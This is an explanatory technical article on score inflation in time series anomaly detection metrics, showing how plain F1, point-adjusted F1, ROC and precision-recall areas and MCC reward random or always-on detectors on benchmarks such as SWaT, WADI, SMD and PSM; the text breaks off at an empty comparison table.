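# Do anomaly-detection metrics reward random or trivial detectors? Score inflation and how to test for it

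## How is an anomaly detector scored, and what would it mean for a score to be inflated?

Time series anomaly detection means finding when something unusual happened in a recorded signal. A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the water level in a tank every second or the load on a server every minute. It may hold one number per time step (univariate) or several, one for each sensor (multivariate). Operators of water plants, data centres and spacecraft have more signals than their staff can watch, so they use software detectors that raise an alarm when a signal looks wrong.

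Researchers compare these detectors on public datasets with known anomalies, usually by giving each detector a single score. The comparison is only useful if a detector cannot score high without using the signal, but under some popular measures it can. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used variant of the F1 score and found that random guessing reached 0.96 out of a possible 1 on one of their datasets.

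### From a signal to alarms

Each time step in a benchmark dataset has a label, which is 1 if the dataset's makers consider the step anomalous and 0 otherwise. An unbroken run of 1s is called an anomaly segment, or event. The prevalence, γ, is the share of time steps labeled 1.

Most detectors train without labels, on data that is wholly or mostly normal. Many learn to reconstruct the signal or forecast its next value, and treat a large error as a sign of an anomaly. They all output an anomaly score for each time step, with higher scores meaning more anomalous. Every step with a score above a threshold raises an alarm, and the share of steps that raise an alarm is the alarm rate, q.

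A detector's score depends heavily on who picks the threshold and whether they have seen the test labels. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023), a survey of twenty metrics, mentions rules as simple as the mean score plus some number of standard deviations, which a plant operator could use. Research papers often try every threshold against the test labels and report the best result, which no operator could do. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) points out that results then depend heavily on the choice of threshold, though its own comparison also uses the thresholds that gave the best scores. The result is a best-threshold score, and even a detector with no skill benefits from having its threshold chosen this way.

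### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest way to score a set of alarms is to go through the series step by step and count. An alarm on an anomalous step is a true positive (TP), an alarm on a normal step is a false positive (FP), and silence on an anomalous step is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of alarms that fall on anomalous steps, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of anomalous steps that get an alarm, TP / (TP + FN). Neither works alone. An alarm that never stops has perfect recall, and a detector that flags only the single most blatant step has perfect precision. The usual headline number is therefore F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

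F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a high F1 requires both to be high. Plain F1, or point-wise F1, is computed one time step at a time with no further adjustment.

As an example, suppose three detectors run on a series of 10,000 time steps with five anomaly segments of 100 steps each, so 500 steps are anomalous and the prevalence is 5%. Detector A doesn't use the signal and flags a random 2% of steps. Detector B doesn't use the signal either and flags every step. Detector C uses the signal. It flags 30 steps in each of four segments, misses the fifth segment, and flags 20 normal steps. The counts for A are averages.

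| Detector | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (random, 2% of steps) | 10 | 190 | 490 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B (always on) | 500 | 9,500 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.095 |
| C (finds four segments) | 120 | 20 | 380 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.375 |

C scores highest, as it should. But B scores three times as much as A, even though the alarms from both are unrelated to the anomalies. A and B could even be the same detector with different thresholds. If it gives every step a random score between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.98 produces A and a threshold of 0 produces B. The plain F1 of a blind detector therefore depends on how often it raises an alarm, as well as on the prevalence of anomalies.

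Other measures avoid picking a threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of normal steps that raise an alarm, as the threshold decreases. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. The area under either curve is between 0 and 1. For the ROC curve, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, regard such measures as testing only the detector's scores, whereas F1 at a fixed threshold tests the detector and the threshold rule together. But Sørbø and Ruocco note that the area may give weight to thresholds nobody would use.

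The two areas can differ widely when anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector on the series above catches all 500 anomalous steps and also raises 500 false alarms. Its false positive rate, which the ROC curve plots, is only 5.3% because there are 9,500 normal steps. But half its alarms are wrong, so its precision, which the precision-recall curve plots, is only 50%. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) reports that a detector called MSCAD has an ROC area of 0.89 and a precision-recall area of 0.52 from the same scores on the univariate series of TSB-AD, a large benchmark collection.

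### Why segments make step-by-step counting awkward

Detector C alerts its operator to four events out of five, with 20 false alarms in 10,000 steps. Many operators would be happy with that, but its plain F1 is only 0.375 because it misses most of the time steps in each segment it finds. Garg and colleagues hold that detecting events matters more than detecting individual time steps. A practical argument for this view is that an operator who gets one alert will inspect the data and find out how far the anomaly extends. This reasoning led to point adjustment, a protocol that counts a whole segment as detected once a detector flags any step in it. Sørbø and Ruocco also note that the argument has a limit, because the operator may look and find nothing if the anomaly is subtle and much longer than the alert.

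Labels are also imprecise. In SWaT, a dataset of attacks on a scaled-down water treatment plant, the label covers the whole period of an attack even if the signal is abnormal only occasionally. Kim and colleagues found stretches inside the labelled periods that look more like normal operation than like the other anomalies. Leaving such a stretch unflagged may be correct given the signal, but it still lowers recall. Small delays also lower the score. If a detector on the 10,000-step series flags five runs of 100 steps, each starting 50 steps late, then half the steps it flags are normal, half the anomalous steps are missed, and plain F1 is 0.5.

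The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB) allows for vague anomaly boundaries by widening the labels. Labellers mark only where each anomaly starts, and that point becomes the centre of a window. All windows have the same length, and together they cover 10% of the data. As Sørbø and Ruocco point out, at least half of the labelled steps are therefore ones the labellers considered normal. A detector that agreed perfectly with the labellers would have a recall of at most 0.5 and a plain F1 of at most 0.67.

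### The benchmarks

How much a scoring rule favours guesswork depends on the dataset, mainly on its prevalence and segment lengths. The table below takes its figures for SWaT, WADI, MSL and SMAP from *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), and those for SMD from Kim and colleagues. *SimAD* (2024) gives the prevalence of PSM, and *Edge Conditional Node Update Graph Neural Network* (2024) describes its origin. Lyu computed the medians for the UCR archive in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026). The remaining figures come from *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) by Liu and Paparrizos, who built TSB-AD from 40 older datasets after removing series with bad labels.

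| Benchmark | Domain | Prevalence | Typical segment length (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment testbed under attack | 12.1% | mean 1,560 |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed under attack | 5.8% | mean 713 |
| SMD | 28 servers at an internet company | 4.2% | mean 90 |
| MSL | Telemetry from NASA's Curiosity rover | 10.5% | mean 215 |
| SMAP | Telemetry from a NASA soil-moisture satellite | 12.8% | mean 821 |
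| PSM | Application servers at eBay | 27.8% | mean 339 |
| NAB | Server metrics, advert clicks, road traffic, tweets | about 10%, by design | mean 370 |
| UCR archive | 250 series: heartbeats, gait, power demand and others | median 0.34% | median 101 |
| TSB-AD | 1,070 series from many fields | 2.4% univariate, 5.1% multivariate | mean 180 univariate, 583 multivariate |

Prevalence ranges from about 0.3% at the UCR median to about 13% on SMAP, with PSM much higher at 27.8%. These figures depend on which copy of the data is used. Liu and Paparrizos list PSM at 11.2% because their copy has about the same number of anomalous steps as the usual test set, some 24,400, but is 217,624 steps long instead of 87,841. Garg and colleagues list SWaT at 4.65%, in a shorter test set whose longest event lasts 28 minutes. A blind detector's score on one copy of a benchmark may therefore be quite wrong for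 another copy with the same name.

Some segments are also much longer than the averages suggest. One in SWaT runs for 35,900 steps, about two-thirds of all the anomalous steps in the test set. A detector that flagged exactly that segment and missed the other 34 would have a precision of 1, a recall of about 0.66 and a plain F1 of about 0.79. The best of the seven published methods that Kim and colleagues compared on SWaT has a plain F1 of 0.81. That method may have found more than one event, but it would be hard to tell from its plain F1.

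### What counts as inflation

A metric inflates scores when it gives a detector with no skill a score that would pass for skill. A no-skill detector is one whose output carries no information about where the anomalies are. Detectors A and B are both examples. Lyu adds some less obvious ones, including a single spike at a random place, spikes at regular intervals, and a random walk, which drifts smoothly and so looks more like the output of a real detector than pure noise does. An untrained neural network is not a no-skill detector, because it responds to the signal. Kim and colleagues show that its anomaly score roughly tracks the size of the input, so a sudden jump in a sensor reading raises the score. The chance level is the score that a specified no-skill detector earns on a given dataset, under a given metric and threshold rule.

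"Would pass for skill" can mean three things. Scoring the 10,000-step example by accuracy, the share of all steps that a detector gets right, shows all three. A silent detector, which never raises an alarm, is right on the 9,500 normal steps, so its accuracy is 95%.

That is absolute inflation, a score that looks high on its own. The silent detector would score even higher, 99.66%, at the median prevalence of the UCR archive. Absolute inflation is probably the least harmful kind, since a reader who knows the chance level can allow for it, but papers seldom report that level.

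Relative inflation means that a no-skill detector scores about as well as real ones. Detector C, for example, has an accuracy of 96%, only one point above a detector that flags nothing. Lyu counts a metric as inflated on a series if a no-skill detector reaches at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors. The scores need not be high. On SMAP, Kim and colleagues measured a plain F1 of 0.227 for random scores, and 0.227 and 0.228 for the neural-network detectors OmniAnomaly and USAD. Either a lenient metric or weak detectors could produce such a tie. Weak detectors seem the better explanation here, because a third network, DAGMM, reached 0.333 on the same data, so a detector can beat random scores under this metric.

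Rank inversion, where the metric scores noise above a detector that has real skill, is worse. If C had raised 130 false alarms instead of 20, its accuracy would have been 94.9%, just below that of the detector that does nothing. A published comparison by Kim and colleagues includes a case on the WADI dataset. GDN, a graph neural network, has a plain F1 of 0.57 there, against 0.109 for random scores, so it is clearly detecting some anomalies. After point adjustment, GDN has an F1 of 0.855 and the random scores have 0.965, so choosing by adjusted F1 would mean rejecting the detector that works.

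Plain F1 does fairly well by these standards in the example, because C ranks first and B, the better of the two blind detectors, scores only a quarter as much as C. The 5% prevalence helps keep the blind detectors' scores low. On PSM, where prevalence is 27.8%, an always-on detector gets a plain F1 of 0.44, which is higher than C's score here.

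## What do plain F1 and the area measures give a detector that knows nothing?

In the 10,000-step example, a detector that flags a random 2% of steps has a plain F1 of 0.03, and an always-on alarm has 0.095. Both come from a formula that works for any random detector on any dataset.

### The floor under plain F1

Suppose a detector flags a random share q of the time steps in a series with prevalence γ. Its alarms have nothing to do with the labels, so a share γ of them land on anomalous steps by luck, and precision is γ. The alarms also cover a share q of the anomalous steps, so recall is q. The harmonic mean of the two is

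F1 ≈ 2γq / (γ + q)

This score always rises with q. F1 equals twice the true positives, divided by the number of alarms plus the number of anomalous steps. Doubling the random alarms doubles the true positives on average, but the number of anomalous steps stays the same, so the denominator less than doubles. The best strategy for a detector with no information is therefore to flag everything. With q = 1, the formula becomes

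F1 = 2γ / (1 + γ)

| Alarm rate q | γ = 0.3% | γ = 5% | γ = 13% | γ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| equal to γ | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.006 | 0.091 | 0.206 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.006 | 0.095 | 0.230 | 0.667 |

A random detector that flags as many points as there are anomalies has an expected F1 of γ, the fraction of points that are anomalous. When anomalies are rare, flagging every point nearly doubles that score.

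The value 2γ/(1 + γ) is also the minimum for every best-threshold score, because the search includes a threshold low enough to flag every step, as the all-positive detector does. Even a detector that gives anomalies lower scores than normal data gets at least this value.

### Measured random scores

Kim and colleagues gave every time step a random score between 0 and 1, picked the best threshold, and averaged over five random seeds. Without point adjustment, their results were almost exactly at the floor.

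| Dataset | Prevalence they list | 2γ/(1 + γ) | Measured plain F1 of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI | 5.77% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| MSL | 10.5% | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| SMAP | 12.8% | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| SMD | 4.21% | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| SWaT | 12.33% | 0.220 | 0.216 |

The SMD figure is an average over 28 machines with different prevalences. The floor rises with prevalence, but at a decreasing rate, so the average of the 28 floors is slightly lower than the floor at the average prevalence. That may explain the 0.001 shortfall.

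The SWaT gap is larger, probably because of the listed prevalence. Solving the formula for γ gives γ = F1/(2 − F1), so an F1 of 0.216 implies a prevalence of 12.1%. Gim and Min (2023), in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, list 12.1% for SWaT and measured an F1 of 0.217 for random scores.

The same check turns up other errors in dataset descriptions. Gim and Min list 10.5% of SMAP's steps as anomalous, but their random scores have an F1 of 0.227, which implies the usual 12.8%. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists one version of WADI at 9.45% and another at 5.31%. Its random detector has an F1 of 0.101 on both, so the rate is probably 5.3% for both versions.

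Sarfraz and colleagues describe their random detector as flagging each step with probability 0.5. At the 12.2% prevalence they give for SWaT, this detector would have an F1 of 0.196. They report 0.218, which is within 0.001 of the F1 for flagging every step. Their search for the best threshold apparently chose one that flags every step.

### Why the search ends at "flag everything"

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that any uninformative classifier maximises its expected F1 by labelling every item positive, whatever the prevalence. They also proved a more general result that helps explain why. If a classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, so that 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are positive, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1. A calibrated classifier with no information gives every item the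 same score, the prevalence γ. Its maximum F1 is 2γ/(1 + γ), so the best threshold is γ/(1 + γ). This is less than γ, so every item is labelled positive.

They saw this in a system that tags biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853 subject terms. They chose a threshold for each term to maximise the average F1 over all terms. The model had no useful information for some rare terms, and the system assigned several of these, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

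Short series with very rare anomalies are an exception, because a high threshold can beat the floor by chance. If a detector flags only its top-scoring step and that step happens to be anomalous, precision is 1, and F1 on a series of n steps is about 2/(1 + γn). This beats the floor if the series is shorter than roughly 1/γ² steps, which is 400 steps at 5% prevalence but about 110,000 at 0.3%. Lipton and colleagues simulated the threshold search on a million random scores at a time, and at the lowest prevalences it tended to select thresholds that flagged almost nothing.

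Sarfraz and colleagues' results on series from the UCR archive fit this. In one series, 102 of 5,200 steps are anomalous, and random scores get a plain F1 of 0.039, against a floor of 0.038. In another, only 10 of 4,500 steps are anomalous, and random scores get 0.030, against a floor of 0.004. Luck raised the second score to almost seven times its floor, but 0.030 is still too low to be mistaken for skill.

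### Building the floor into the score

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, argue that the baseline to beat under F1 is the always-positive classifier, and they rescale precision and recall to take account of it. Precision gain is

(precision − γ) / ((1 − γ) × precision)

and recall gain has the same form. Each is 0 when the original measure equals γ and 1 when it is perfect. F1 gain is the average of the two.

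An always-on alarm has a precision equal to the prevalence γ and a recall of 1, so its precision gain is 0, its recall gain is 1, and its F1 gain is 0.5 at any prevalence. A detector with an F1 gain below 0.5 therefore does worse than an always-on alarm. An F1 gain of 0 corresponds to a plain F1 of γ, which is the score for random alarms raised at rate γ. In the 10,000-step example, detector C has an F1 gain of 0.91, the always-on detector B has 0.5, and detector A, which raises a few random alarms, has −0.79.

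F1 gain is good for checking whether a detector beats the baseline, since the baseline score is the same on every dataset. It is less useful for judging how good a detector is. At 0.3% prevalence, a detector with a plain F1 of only 0.05 has an F1 gain of 0.94. That detector is well above chance, but more than nine in ten of its alarms could be false.

Flach and Kull also object to averaging F1 scores, which is common when a benchmark contains many series. The floor depends on prevalence, so it differs between series. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, two tasks have prevalences of 50% and 10%. Flagging everything scores 0.67 on the first and 0.18 on the second, an average of 0.42. A perfect score on the 10% task would raise the average to about 0.83, but a perfect score on the 50% task would raise it only to 0.59. The sparse task counts for more in the average because its lower floor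 leaves more room for improvement.

### Chance levels of the areas and the Matthews coefficient

The area measures use every threshold, so a blind detector can't gain by choosing a low one. At any threshold, random scores flag the same share of anomalous steps as of normal steps. Recall therefore equals the false positive rate, the ROC curve is a straight diagonal, and the area under it is 0.5 at every prevalence. Precision equals the prevalence γ at every threshold, so the precision-recall curve is a flat line at height γ. The area under it is about γ, which is 0.128 on SMAP and 0.0034 at the median prevalence of the UCR archive.

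The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well alarms and labels correlate. It also counts true negatives (TN), the normal steps without an alarm:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC ranges from −1 to 1, and *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* uses it as the main score. For random alarms, the two products in the numerator are equal on average, so the chance level is 0. Detector A's numerator is 10 × 9,310 − 190 × 490 = 0, so its MCC is 0, while C's is 0.44. For an always-on alarm, the formula gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 0. MCC's main advantage over F1 here is that extra random alarms don't raise its expected value.

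Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) checked these chance levels by simulation in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*. They varied the ratio of anomalous to normal samples from 99:1 to 1:99, generated 100 sets of random predictions at each ratio, and computed all four measures. They rescaled the MCC to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 on their scale is 0 on the usual one.

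| Measure | Average for random predictions | Average size of upward deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | about 0.5 at every ratio | up to about 0.25 |
| Precision-recall area | roughly the share of anomalies | up to about 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.5 at 50:50, rising to about 0.70 when anomalies dominate | typically below 0.05 |
| MCC, rescaled | about 0.5 at every ratio | typically below 0.05 |

The averages agree with the theory, but the F1 figures depend on how many samples the detector flags. A detector that flags every sample would score 0.67 at 50:50 and 0.995 at 99:1. One that flags each sample with a coin flip would score 0.50 and 0.66, much closer to what Hermary and colleagues found. Their F1 baseline is therefore the chance level for a detector that flags about half the samples, which is too low to compare with a best-threshold score.

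They warn that a single lucky run could reach an ROC area of about 0.75. This is probably an effect of small samples. With only one anomalous sample, a random detector's ROC area is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the runs that land above 0.5 average exactly 0.75. On WADI, which has about 10,000 anomalous steps, the standard deviation of the ROC area is only about 0.003 if every step gets an independent random score. The ROC area varies much more with smooth noise because neighbouring steps have similar scores, and Lyu found random walks to be the most effective no-skill detector against ROC measures.

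### Scoring by window raises the floor

Prevalence depends on the data and on how evaluators count anomalies. Some split the series into windows and score each window. *TPA-AD* (2026), a method for detecting bearing faults, uses windows of 512 steps and treats a window as anomalous if any step in it is, so one anomalous step can add 511 normal ones to the anomalous class.

If segments are L steps long and far apart, windows of w steps have a prevalence of about γ × (1 + (w − 1)/L). In the 10,000-step example, with its 100-step segments, this gives:

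| Scoring unit | Prevalence | Plain F1 of an always-on alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 5% | 0.095 |
| 100-step windows | 10% | 0.18 |
| 512-step windows | 31% | 0.47 |

The increase is greatest when segments are short compared with the windows. *Noise-Resilient Point-wise Anomaly Detection in Time Series Using Weak Segment Labels* (2025) shows the increase on real data. In its training split of SMD, 463 of roughly 4,960 windows of 100 steps contain an anomaly. The anomaly rate is 9.3% for windows, compared with 4.2% for steps, which raises the floor from 0.08 to 0.17. On MSL, where 99 of about 516 windows are anomalous, the floor rises from 0.19 to 0.32. The paper reports window-level and step-level F1 separately, which avoids confusing them.

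Windows can also increase the alarm rate. Detector A flags a random 2% of steps, but if one alarm is enough to flag a window, it flags 87% of 100-step windows. Its F1 rises from 0.03 to 0.18 without any change to the detector. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) also states that scores should rise with window length, because longer windows around real anomalies include alarms that would otherwise count as false positives.

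Higher prevalence also raises the F1 of real detectors. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, works out how precision changes with the ratio of positive to negative cases when a classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same. A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 5% has a plain F1 of 0.09 at 0.3% prevalence, 0.58 at 5%, and 0.83 at PSM's 27.8%. When two detectors are tested on different datasets, the higher F1 may therefore reflect only the higher prevalence of anomalies, not a better detector.

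### When plain F1 is inflated

Best-threshold scoring is still common. *No Scale Left Behind* notes that the official TSB-AD code reports the best plain F1 over all thresholds if the user doesn't fix one, and *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) does the same for its TSB-AD results. Under this rule, every detector scores at least the floor, so a blind detector can tie with a poor one but can't outrank a skilled one except by luck. However, readers may mistake the floor itself, such as the 0.44 on PSM, for skill.

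With a fixed threshold, an always-on alarm can outrank a useful detector. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a plain F1 of 0.085 for a random detector on PSM, far below the always-on alarm's score. By the formula, that F1 corresponds to an alarm rate of about 5%. In the same comparison, a detector that uses principal component analysis, a standard linear method, has an F1 of 0.178. Its ROC area of 0.78 shows that it separates anomalies from normal steps better than chance, yet its F1 is less than half that of the always-on alarm.

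Whether plain F1 is inflated therefore depends mostly on how dense the labels are and whether a paper reports the floor. The floor is about 0.22 on SWaT and SMAP, high enough to mislead a reader who assumes that chance scores are near zero. It is 0.007 at the median prevalence of the UCR archive and 0.05 at the average prevalence of the univariate series in TSB-AD. A plain F1 of 0.3 on those univariate series is strong evidence that a detector uses the signal, but on PSM it is worse than the score from flagging every point.

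## What is point adjustment, and why do random alarms score well under it?

A detector that ignores the data gets its best plain F1 score by flagging every step, and that score is low when anomalies are rare. Under point adjustment, it scores best by flagging a few scattered steps instead. If anomaly segments are long, flagging less than 1% of steps at random can score above 0.9 on data where flagging every step scores 0.1.

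### The rule and its origin

Point adjustment (PA) uses the labels to edit a detector's alarms before the evaluator computes F1. It works as follows:

1. Apply the threshold, so that each time step either has an alarm or doesn't.
2. Check each labelled anomaly segment for alarms. If there is at least one, mark every step in the segment as flagged. If there is none, leave the segment alone.
3. Compute precision, recall and F1 step by step from the edited alarms. Steps outside the segments keep whatever they had.

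The resulting score is called PA-F1. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced the rule in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*. They had built a detector called Donut for a large internet company's business figures, such as page views and orders, recorded once a minute. They argued that operators generally don't care about step-by-step scores, and that an alert anywhere in a continuous anomaly is acceptable "if the delay is not too long". They thought other metrics designed around this preference had not caught on because they were too complicated, so they chose a simple rule.

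They illustrated it with ten time steps, two anomaly segments and a threshold of 0.5:

| Step | Label | Anomaly score | Alarm | Adjusted alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 2 | normal | 0.4 | no | no |
| 3 | anomalous | 0.3 | no | yes |
| 4 | anomalous | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 5 | anomalous | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 6 | normal | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 7 | normal | 0.2 | no | no |
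| 8 | anomalous | 0.3 | no | no |
| 9 | anomalous | 0.4 | no | no |
| 10 | anomalous | 0.3 | no | no |

The detector flags two of the three steps in the first segment, so the adjustment fills in the missing one. It flags nothing in the second segment, so the adjustment adds nothing there. The false alarms at steps 1 and 6 remain. Precision rises from 0.5 to 0.6, recall from 0.33 to 0.5, and F1 from 0.40 to 0.55. The correction is mild because each segment is only three steps long, so a single alarm can add at most two more true positives.

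Xu and colleagues also reported the alert delay, the time from the start of a segment to the first alarm in it. In the example it is one minute. PA-F1 doesn't depend on this delay.

Software often applies the rule to the anomaly scores instead of the alarms. DeepOD, a Python library of anomaly detectors, has a function that replaces every score in a labelled segment with the highest score in that segment. The two versions give the same result at every threshold, since a segment contains an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold. Adjusting the scores is convenient when searching over thresholds, because the adjustment only has to run once.

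Suppose a detector gives every step a random score between 0 and 1. The highest of 100 such scores is 0.99 on average. Point adjustment gives every step in an anomalous segment the segment's highest score, so each step in a 100-step segment scores about 0.99, while normal steps still average 0.5. The adjusted scores separate anomalous steps from normal ones almost perfectly, although all of the information that separates them came from the labels. Their ROC area is L/(L + 1) for segments of L steps, or 0.99 for L = 100, compared with 0.5 without the adjustment.

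### How the protocol spread

Point adjustment soon spread from web metrics to general benchmarks. Gim and Min cite its use in the papers that introduced the neural-network detectors OmniAnomaly (2019), USAD (2020), THOC (2020) and Anomaly Transformer (2022). In 2021, Kim and colleagues called point adjustment a fundamental step in evaluating such detectors and noted that some papers reported only the adjusted F1.

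Other papers never adopted point adjustment. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series*, Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues (2022) complain that reported scores vary considerably between papers, and they cite the uneven use of point adjustment as an example. A reader who compares an adjusted F1 from one paper with a plain F1 from another could easily mistake the effect of the adjustment for a better detector.

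Papers still differ on whether to report the adjusted score. *RATFM* (2025), which applies large pretrained time series models to anomaly detection, leaves it out because it often gives unrealistically high recall. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports it alongside plain F1. It justifies the adjustment on the grounds that a single industrial fault often affects many consecutive time steps, but concedes that the score can be too high.

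### What random alarms earn

Consider a detector that flags each time step independently with probability q. In a segment of L steps, each step has a chance of 1 − q of staying silent, so the whole segment stays silent with probability (1 − q)^L. Otherwise the detector gets credit for all L steps. If every segment has the same length, expected recall after adjustment is

R = 1 − (1 − q)^L

The adjustment doesn't touch normal steps, so false alarms still make up a share (1 − γ)q of all time steps. True positives make up a share γR. With F1 as twice the true positives divided by the number of alarms plus the number of anomalous steps, this gives

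precision ≈ γR / (γR + (1 − γ)q)

PA-F1 ≈ 2γR / (γR + (1 − γ)q + γ)

With segments of a single step, R is just q and the formula turns back into the one for plain F1.

In the running example of 10,000 steps and five 100-step segments, detector A flags a random 2% of steps. It misses a given segment with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so its recall after point adjustment averages about 0.87. The table shows the results for all three detectors, with averages for A.

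| Detector | True positives before | True positives after | False alarms | Adjusted precision | Adjusted recall | Plain F1 | PA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (random, 2% of steps) | 10 | 434 | 190 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| B (always on) | 500 | 500 | 9,500 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| C (finds four segments) | 120 | 400 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.87 |

Point adjustment turns A's ten chance hits into 434 true positives. B gains nothing because it had already flagged every anomalous step, and its 9,500 false alarms remain. C's plain F1 is 13 times as high as A's, but its PA-F1 is only 13% higher.

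Even C's lead over A depends on how A's threshold is chosen. A best-threshold search can pick the highest threshold at which A's random scores flag at least one step in each of the five segments. If fewer than 150 normal steps score above that threshold, A beats C's 0.87. This happens in roughly one random run in three, so noise would quite often outrank a detector that actually finds four of the five events.

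### Why long segments matter most

A random alarm lands on an anomalous step with probability γ. If it is the first alarm in that segment, it adds L true positives. With probability 1 − γ it lands on a normal step and adds one false positive. Early on, when few segments have been hit, a random detector gets about γL/(1 − γ) true positives for each false positive. Later alarms more often land in segments that already count as detected, where they add nothing.

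The table shows the best that random alarms can do on average at 5% prevalence, with the alarm rate that achieves it.

| Segment length | True positives per false alarm, at first | Best alarm rate | PA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 5 | 2% | 0.77 |
| 500 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 0.4% | 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 263 | 0.1% | 0.99 |

If anomalous segments are 500 steps long, random alarms on 0.7% of steps put an average of 3.5 alarms in each segment and hit 97% of segments. There are 19 normal steps for each anomalous one, so the same rate produces about 67 false alarms per segment. That is few compared with the 500 steps credited for each hit. With 10-step segments, 67 false alarms would far outnumber the true positives. A PA-F1 of 0.9 is therefore good evidence of skill when segments are about ten steps long, but not when they are 500.

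Kim and colleagues report that segments in benchmark datasets are usually 100 to 5,000 steps long, which corresponds to the lower half of this table. In their plot for 5% prevalence, random scores also get close to 1 at a suitable threshold unless the segment is short.

Random alarms can score well even if the threshold isn't exact. With 500-step segments at 5% prevalence, any alarm rate from about 0.25% to 2.5% gives a PA-F1 of at least 0.8. The threshold can also be chosen without using the labels. If the anomaly scores are pure Gaussian noise, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean flags 2.3% of steps and gives a PA-F1 of 0.82. A threshold at three standard deviations flags only 0.13% and still gives 0.65.

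Point adjustment probably inflated random scores less on the data it was designed for. In the three series that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.41%, 0.59% and 1.54% of the steps are anomalous. If a typical segment lasted an hour, or 60 steps, random alarms would average at most about 0.23 on the sparsest series and 0.47 on the densest, while Donut's best scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.9. A blind detector gains most when segments are long and anomalies are common. In the benchmarks that later papers used, anomaly segments last hundreds of steps and prevalence reaches 13% or more.

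### A slip in the published formula

The paper that made the problem widely known, by Kim and colleagues, gives recall in its main text as 1 − (1/γ)(1 − q)^L, which has an extra factor of 1/γ compared with the derivation above. For detector A, that would make recall 1 − 0.13/0.05, or about −1.65, but recall cannot be negative.

The error is in the probability that all scores in a segment are below the threshold, given that the segment is anomalous. Written as a ratio, this probability has γ in the denominator, but γ also appears in the numerator because random scores are independent of the labels, so the two cancel. The expression for precision contains the same error, and it also counts false alarms as a share q of all steps instead of (1 − γ)q.

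Kim and colleagues give the correct form in their appendix, and Gim and Min derive the same one for a single segment. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, because when segments are long, (1 − q)^L is close to zero at a suitable alarm rate and stays small after division by γ.

### Segments of different lengths

Real datasets mix short and long segments. Recall is then an average over segments, weighted by length:

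R = Σ (L_m / total anomalous steps) × (1 − (1 − q)^(L_m))

Here L_m is the length of segment m. Random alarms are most likely to hit long segments, which also have the most weight in the average.

SWaT is an extreme case because one 35,900-step segment holds about two-thirds of its anomalous steps. A detector that flags one in 10,000 steps at random raises about 45 alarms in the 449,919-step test set, but has a 97% chance of hitting that segment. If it hits no other anomalous segment, its PA-F1 is about 0.79, the same as if it had flagged exactly that segment.

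Catching the other 34 segments, which average about 550 steps, takes a few more alarms. At an alarm rate of 0.6%, the formula gives a PA-F1 of about 0.97 on SWaT.

### Random scores against published methods

Kim and colleagues also scored their random detector with point adjustment, again at the best threshold, on the same five benchmarks. For comparison, they collected published or reproduced scores for seven neural-network detectors: USAD, DAGMM, LSTM-VAE, OmniAnomaly, MSCRED, THOC and GDN.

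Random scores beat all seven methods on SWaT, WADI, MSL and SMAP, but on SMD the best trained detector scored higher. The table compares the measured values with those the formula gives for each dataset's prevalence and mean segment length, assuming that all segments in a dataset are equally long.

| Dataset | Mean segment length | True positives per false alarm, at first | PA-F1 from the formula | Measured PA-F1 of random scores |
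|---|---|---|---|---|
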